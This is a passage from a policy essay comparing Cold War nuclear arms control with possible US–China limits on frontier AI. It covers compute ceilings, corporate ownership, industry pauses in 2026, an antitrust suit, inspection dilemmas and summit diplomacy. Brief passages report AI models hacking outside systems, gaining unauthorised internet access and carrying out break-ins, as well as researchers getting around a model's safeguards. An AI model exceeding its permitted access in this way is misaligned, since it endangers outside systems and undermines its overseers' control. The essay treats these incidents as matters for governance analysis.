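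Compute is likely to become outdated as a measure of AI capability faster than launcher counts did as a measure of nuclear forces. The United States had as many missile launchers in 1979 as in 1972, but the warheads on its long-range forces more than doubled over the decade. This was a serious weakness in SALT I, which limited launchers. If AI efficiency tripled every year, a fixed amount of compute would do nine times as much after two years.

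Counting errors would also matter more with AI. Once each superpower had thousands of warheads, a hidden stock of fifty would not have let either win a war, so a treaty could work with a rough count. A developer that has trained one dangerous model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so inspectors who missed a single training run could miss what the treaty was meant to prevent.

Negotiators could offset the decay by lowering a compute ceiling every year. To choose each new ceiling, they would have to agree on how much more a given amount of compute could now achieve, which they could learn only by testing models on benchmarks.

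## What changes when companies, not states, build the dangerous technology?

A government that wants to test an unreleased frontier model has to ask the company that owns it. American and Soviet negotiators did not need a company's permission, because their governments owned the missiles and warheads they discussed.

### How the American government owned the bomb

In the summer of 1946, while diplomats were arguing over the Baruch Plan, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of them for a bomb within a reasonable time. Only the Commission could lawfully make atomic weapons, and it needed the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The president also decided how much material the Commission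 produced.

Contractors did much of the work on American nuclear weapons. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. But a company that produced bomb material for the Atomic Energy Commission had to report on its work, accept frequent inspections and ask permission before subcontracting. It could not patent an invention that was useful only for weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies run nuclear power stations under licence, but the government still owned the fuel.

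The 1946 Act made almost everything about atomic weapons secret unless the Commission released it. Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could face execution. Outside scientists therefore knew too little to correct the government, but Congress gave it a committee of advisers who knew enough to do so. The president appointed its nine civilian members, who had to meet at least four times a year. In October 1949 the committee, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it three months later.

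Congress also provided that any part of the Act that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse once the Senate or Congress approved the agreement. The Soviet government had little need for such a clause because its own ministries built the weapons.

State ownership did not remove self-interest. In 1978 the directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore helped persuade President Carter to back away from a complete ban on nuclear tests. They argued that the weapons would become unreliable without testing, but a ban would also have ended much of their laboratories' work. Still, the president they were advising could have ordered them to stop.

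### How Washington hears about a dangerous model

The American government depends mostly on AI companies to tell it what their models can do. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

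Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The interruption lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

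Eye on AI's *The Trump administration’s ban on Anthropic’s AI models is a licensing regime* reports that researchers at Amazon, not the government, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. The government did not publish its order or its reasons at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Officials in Beijing could have concluded that Washington had found something alarming, or that it was punishing a company it disliked.

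Employees are often the first to see a danger, but they depend on the company for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak recalls hearing that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and responds that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence does not settle whether that is true. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Ten days earlier, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives disregarded internal safety warnings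 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Government scientists could also be punished for disagreeing. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. But by then his committee had given its advice in an official report that the president had to answer. The researchers at OpenAI had no comparable official position, and METR, the outside organization they were talking to, can only publish and try to persuade people.

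### Warnings from people with something to sell

When an AI company warns about AI, listeners can usually find a commercial motive. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers, which Quartz read as partly "a positioning statement". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". President Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that he thinks would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

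One possible answer to Trump is that the executives mean what they say. Another is that a company the size of OpenAI could afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. Both could be true of the same executive, and a foreign government has no good way to tell how much weight to give each.

In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than a decision that costs the company money would be.

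### The pauses of 2026 and the antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Under the plan he summarises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

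OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

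Anthropic gave something up by delaying six weeks, which is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but the delay probably gained the world very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which may explain much of the gap between six weeks and a few days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

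Six days after Amodei's proposal, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint uses no leaked documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied that safety work need not wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

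Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, because customers would get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. No customer could have sued the superpowers for agreeing to build fewer missiles. If the plaintiffs win, a company could still hold back alone, which is the worst outcome for a player in Jervis's Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, but the companies could not promise one another to hold back jointly. In July senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

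A government could solve this problem by requiring the slowdown, since the complaint relies partly on no agency having done so. Congress may be less willing to let the companies arrange it themselves. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would exempt them from antitrust law.

### Can Washington make companies keep a promise?

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos shows that Washington can almost immediately stop an American company from offering a model. It does not always need a formal order. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

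The legal basis is much weaker. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) presents the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The Commerce Department probably relied on a law about exporting sensitive technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls that law a poor fit and notes that in May 2025 the same administration scrapped a rule that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company challenging a limit in court would have plenty to argue.

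Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* describes the bad feeling that followed, which led some observers to suspect that the June order was revenge. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one (HSF Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic saw a danger in what its own government wanted to do and acted on it. A contractor at Hanford could have given up its contract, but it could not have kept the plutonium and decided who might use it.

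On 29 September Trump tried persuasion. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The June order was compulsory but had no published standard. To keep a promise to China, Washington would need a standard it could enforce.

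Private ownership does not rule out treaty limits, since countries have made companies obey treaties before. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Klyman and Piliero suggest as a model, each state is responsible for what its companies do in space. The INF Treaty allowed Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of a private company's rocket-motor plant in Utah. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, international inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants. But a limit on frontier AI would apply to the main product of OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas those chemical companies did not depend on nerve gas for their income.

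### What could Beijing promise?

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong. But the Communist Party has more ways to influence them than Washington has to influence American companies. The Party has branches inside most large firms. Under rules from 2023, developers must register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment. State investors hold small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November 2020, regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech.

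If China's leaders decided to restrain AI development, companies would find it very hard to refuse openly, but some might cheat secretly. In 2021 the government banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses many specialised machines and a lot of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer and recovered to about a fifth within months. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, because few companies could attempt one.

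American officials would probably worry more about a company that cheated because Beijing told it to. One precedent is Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union set up soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It looked like a civilian drug developer but secretly worked on biological weapons. With a private company, a government could also blame the company if anyone found out. Washington could use the same excuse, though Beijing would be less likely to accept it after seeing two of Anthropic's models disappear by government order.

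### Models that neither state can recall

Washington could make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos because the company ran them on computers it controlled. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Running the model is harder than copying it. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13. A practical system might use 16, which would cost $480,000 at $30,000 each. That expense offers some protection against individuals but not much against a company or a well-funded criminal group, and users can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them.

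The developer's safeguards come with the model, but Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove them with further training. A government can forbid a release, but once people have copies, neither the government nor the developer can recall them. Afina and Lewis regard this as one reason AI may be impossible to contain.

Open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in July 2026. An agreement between the United States and China to limit closed models but not open ones might therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only months. The two countries would also have to stop open releases, at least above some level of danger. American pressure may make this harder. According to Eye on AI, the June order alarmed European customers and delighted Chinese open-source developers. A customer who fears another withdrawal has good reason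 to prefer a model that no government can switch off.

### Can companies be more open than weapons laboratories?

Private development can aid restraint because a company can stop without waiting for a rival government to sign an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. States can also stop without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did so with nuclear tests in late 1958, and their pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. That is far longer than any AI company has paused so far.

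Companies have a better record than states of admitting failures. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. The CIA learned of it within a few years and also kept quiet. By contrast, Anthropic reported its models' break-ins within weeks of finding them and included details that embarrassed the company.

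Amodei thinks competition can encourage this sort of behaviour. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible for companies that compete for the same few thousand people in San Francisco, but it gives him much less influence over a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou.

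Openness of this kind lasts only as long as a company thinks it worthwhile. The antitrust suit gives executives a reason to say less, because the plaintiffs built their case from public statements by the heads of the AI companies about slowing down.

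## Does AI's commercial value make restraint too costly?

When the superpowers limited their missiles, they gave up some military options but lost no sales. Any effect on their budgets was a small saving. A limit on frontier AI would reduce companies' income, and it might deprive everyone else of useful products and economic growth.

### How much would a limit give up?

Companies in the United States are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecoms booms took.

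The economy has gained much less so far than these sums suggest. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. He estimates that the building boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when combined with the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, with no recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model.

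These figures cover the effect of building data centres but not of using AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting gains, but are very unsure of the size and timing.

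The cost of restraint depends heavily on those future gains. If AI would otherwise add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, a country that gave it up completely would end the decade with an economy about 1 percent smaller than it could have had. The loss would be about 5 percent if AI would add 0.5 points a year, and about 14 percent at 1.5 points. A delay would cost much less. At 0.5 points a year, starting one year late would leave the economy about half a percent smaller than otherwise while the gains lasted.

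Whether such a price is too high depends on the danger. Suppose a limit cost 0.5 percent of GDP a year and removed all of AI's danger, and count a catastrophe as the loss of forty years' output. The limit would be worth its price if the danger were above 0.0125 percent a year, or one in 8,000. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final forecast for 2100 implies a danger of about 0.26 percent a year, some twenty times that threshold, while the sceptics' forecast implies about an eighth of the threshold. A real limit would remove only part of the danger, which raises the threshold, but counting the loss to later generations would lower it.

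The losses would also be concentrated. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Wachter and Wachter write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, were likely to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Each year of investment gives more shareholders and lenders a reason to oppose a limit.

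### Why inspections can be dangerous

A government willing to accept the economic cost of restraint would still want to know that its rival was holding back too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) begins with the puzzle that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though armed forces used up about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own side attack. A deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no such arrangement exists.

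Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. To be sure no weapons remained, inspectors had to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and question the security service that guarded him. American officials took his resistance as a sign he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

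The superpowers had a milder version of this problem. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories. For the INF Treaty they devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

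In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, rivals could always make a deal if inspections exposed nothing else, because building weapons costs money and a deal saves it. Commercial AI weakens this result. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state in their model keeps its promise not to build if:

chance of being found out × reward for complying ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of building

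Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing an advantage worth 100. The temptation to cheat is 10 − 5 = 5. If the state receives a reward of 20 for complying and loses it if caught cheating, it will comply as long as the chance of being found out is at least 25 percent. Now suppose the programme earns 5 from customers instead of costing 5. The temptation rises to 15, so the chance of being found out has to be at least 75 percent. If the reward were less than 15, even certain detection would not be enough.

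The reward for restraint is also likely to be smaller with AI. In the model, the reward is what both sides save by not arming and fighting. Two countries that limited profitable AI systems would give up income, so nearly all of their reward would have to come from avoiding a war or a disaster. They would therefore need a stronger shared fear than the superpowers did.

### Distinguishability and integration

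Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a drone that surveys crops may be identical to one that finds targets. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the equipment more closely.

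Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When the technology is used everywhere, an inspector checking one thing will see many others. Integration therefore determines how much harm inspectors could do by seeing as much as they need to, an amount that depends on distinguishability.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites can do much of the checking | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
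| **Hard to distinguish** | Uranium enrichment and reactors: close inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, modern satellites and AI: the "dead zone" |

A technology's place in the table can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s both superpowers kept their missiles in remote underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise this change in deployment, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I after an attempted missile freeze failed in 1964. The two explanations are compatible, because satellite photographs are more useful when missile sites and space launch sites look different.

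Civilian uses of space complicated efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian and refused. Those talks failed, as did two more rounds in the 1980s.

The usual complaint about AI, that it has both civilian and military uses, applies to nuclear technology too. In both cases, the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. The same centrifuges, for example, can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The main difference is that AI is spreading into almost everything, while nuclear technology has few uses. Horowitz and Kahn point out in AI Frontiers that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. An inspector inside a nuclear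 power station learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry.

### What happens in the dead zone

Suppose the United States and China agreed that their armed forces could use AI to manage supplies but not to choose targets. The government checking compliance would reject a count of chips as useless, because the same chips, and even the same model, could do either job. Its inspectors might find out how the AI was being used by reading the model's code, training data and records of use. But the other government would reject that as spying, because the inspectors would also learn valuable commercial secrets and how its forces plan to fight.

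Daley finds a similar problem in monitoring the computing that developers use for training. The same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Records that prove a company kept within a limit might also reveal how quickly its country could redirect those chips in a crisis. Better AI could make the problem worse, because future models might extract much more from records that look harmless today. A government that worries about this will hand over less. Its rival will then become more suspicious and ask for more, which will worry the first government further.

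The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system more than fifty years after countries signed it, partly because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley notes that ordinary politics also contributed, including arguments over export controls and drug companies' secrets.

A government that is frightened enough, or sceptical enough of its own officials, may decide that some of its secrets are not worth keeping. Vaynman and Volpe therefore seem to overstate their case when they argue that the obstacles to inspecting AI would remain whatever the political conditions. Soviet leaders refused close inspections for decades, until Gorbachev's government concluded that military secrecy mostly protected the military's own bureaucratic waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the generals without much affecting the balance of power.

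### The proposal for an AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe want to stop AI from making other weapons harder to recognise, though they do not expect a treaty to control AI itself. For instance, a cargo ship with an AI navigator could carry missiles and sail without a crew, and nobody could tell it from an ordinary cargo ship at a distance.

They propose a "cartel" of the leading AI states and companies, which would agree on standards to keep military AI recognisable. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips and separate networks, and keep records that let an auditor follow their reasoning. Civilian systems would not need any of this. Members would sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. That group kept India from buying sensitive technology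 until 2008, when it granted India an exemption.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some customers pay more for certified products, as they do for wood from well-managed forests. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the treaty shut it out of markets. Governments can also help members in ways no company could alone, such as by checking shipments at borders, as they do for diamonds under the Kimberley Process. Armed forces are large customers for AI, so a standard they insisted on would be hard for suppliers to ignore.

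The proposal has several weaknesses, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge some of them. It works only if the first country to build AI that matches people at most kinds of work cannot use it to eliminate its rivals, if cheating brings only a small and brief advantage, and if the rules do not expose companies' secrets. A government that fears that a rival could gain a decisive lead already doubts the first condition.

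A mark on military systems would also identify only those that countries chose to mark. To catch a country that left the mark off, inspectors would have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which brings back the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid. Horowitz and Kahn's objection to supplier cartels applies here too, since an army can download an open-weight model.

The cartel would do even less about loss of control. A clearly labelled civilian model could still escape its developers' control. Clear labels might help by making rival armed forces less suspicious of each other, but they would not make the most capable models less dangerous.

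### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear energy had commercial value too, and governments kept much of it while restricting the bomb. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under a programme called Atoms for Peace. The following year Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The IAEA began work in 1957 with a mandate to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

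The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear energy and could expect help with it. The countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would make a Soviet attack less likely.

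So a technology that governments expect to be very valuable can still be limited. The bargain was workable because a country could give up nuclear weapons and still use nuclear power. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Klyman and Piliero noted that AI has no such dividing line.

Even with nuclear power, the separation was imperfect. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel in the United States, hoping that other countries would do the same. The United States could do without this plutonium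 because fresh uranium was available and fairly cheap, but France, Britain and Japan saw commercial or strategic reasons to continue and did not follow Carter's example.

The parallel is even weaker for the United States and China. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers mainly restricted other countries, and did not open their own weapons programmes to the IAEA in exchange for reactors. To restrain AI, the United States and China would each have to accept limits on an industry that it already leads or hopes to lead, and neither has much peaceful AI technology to offer that the other could not develop for itself.

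### Could a limit cover only the most dangerous systems?

A limit that covers both military and civilian AI does not have to distinguish between them. Between the world wars, the great powers capped their battleships, which spies could easily count, but not their air forces, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles. That would have meant giving up civilian cars, lorries and tractors, so nobody was likely to agree.

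A ban on all AI would be just as unattractive, but a limit on only the largest training runs would cost much less. It would apply regardless of a model's purpose, which suits anyone who fears losing control of a civilian system as much as a military one. It also targets the kind of AI for which Vermeer thinks nuclear-style rules might work. Inspectors would still need to know whether a large group of chips was training a new model or running an old one for customers, but not what the customers were asking.

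Such a limit would preserve most of the economic value of existing models. Firms could spend years more learning to use them. Better methods would keep making the models cheaper, but they would also force negotiators to keep lowering the limit.

Developers would probably lose more from a limit than their customers would. A frontier company can charge high prices partly because free, open-weight models take some months to catch up. If a limit stopped frontier models from improving for a year, open-weight models might match them, and prices would fall. Customers would benefit, but companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might not be able to repay the money. Developers would also save some of the money they now spend only because their competitors do. In this respect they resemble the superpowers, and a joint limit could leave them better off than stopping alone would.

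Restraint would require AI companies to give up much more if the most dangerous abilities are also the most valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI that could design its own successors without human help, which companies badly want because it would speed up all their other work. A limit set well above today's models would require developers to give up almost nothing at first. They would give up more as they approached it, and by then they would have built data centres and raised money on the assumption that they could go further.

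## Do Washington and Beijing now see the same danger?

A government would give up profitable AI only if it were badly frightened, and outsiders cannot easily tell what frightens it. Leaders talk about common dangers when they believe in them, but also when they want a friendly summit or hope a rival will slow down.

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether the two governments see the same danger. Official statements are easy to make, so they prove little by themselves, but differences between the two governments' published versions can show where they did not quite agree. Rules and spending at home are better evidence, since a government that makes its own companies guard against a danger probably believes in it. A concession that gives up something valuable, like Khrushchev's removal of his missiles from Cuba, is stronger evidence still. What leaders say in private may be the best evidence,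 but it becomes public late. Kennedy's promise to remove US missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, so anyone who judged the Cuban settlement from public statements in December 1962 would have misunderstood it. People judging the US–China talks now have the same problem, since they may not know what leaders have said in private.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the agenda as the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before President Biden left office.

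The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much as it had treated climate talks. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led the American side, approached the talks as a way to manage the risks of a technology.

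On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, but China had not. Four months before the Lima meeting, China had suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

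The promise made in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control is still the clearest case of a fear about AI that both governments have put in writing. A computer that started a nuclear war by mistake would ruin both countries, whichever of them had built it. But the promise required almost nothing of either government. There is no sign that either wanted a computer to make that decision, and neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The promise also has little to do with frontier models, because a country could keep it while racing to build superintelligence.

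Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention anything either country should refrain from building.

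The Beijing meeting also produced a slogan, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents it as a new vision for relations as a whole. "Strategic stability" is a term from Cold War arms control, where it usually meant a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. Xi uses it much more broadly. The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on its meaning either, as the START I talks showed.

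### The Washington summit of September 2026

The first AI talks under Trump took place the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman, who listed the AI talks after tariff cuts and the new trade and investment councils. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

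Putting AI in the trade talks helps because those officials meet often and have deals to protect. But it also ties AI to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and trade negotiators would not know whether a model had escaped its developers' control.

According to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said at his 24 September meeting with Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

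The White House then issued a fact sheet, and the Chinese government issued a statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the main passages of both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on establishing it |
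| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages match almost word for word, so the two sides had plainly negotiated a common text, but oddly they name the technology differently. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese statement used "artificial intelligence".

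Alignment researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that nobody has built, while the White House also applies "super intelligence" to a chatbot that gives bad advice. An American official who says that the two presidents discussed the dangers of super intelligence may therefore mean the end of humanity or ordinary computer crime.

Neither government has said what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. The summit also led to an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, although the Chinese statement was only a page long and gave few details (Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the new emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make good relations outlast the personal diplomacy behind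 them.

### Shenzhen

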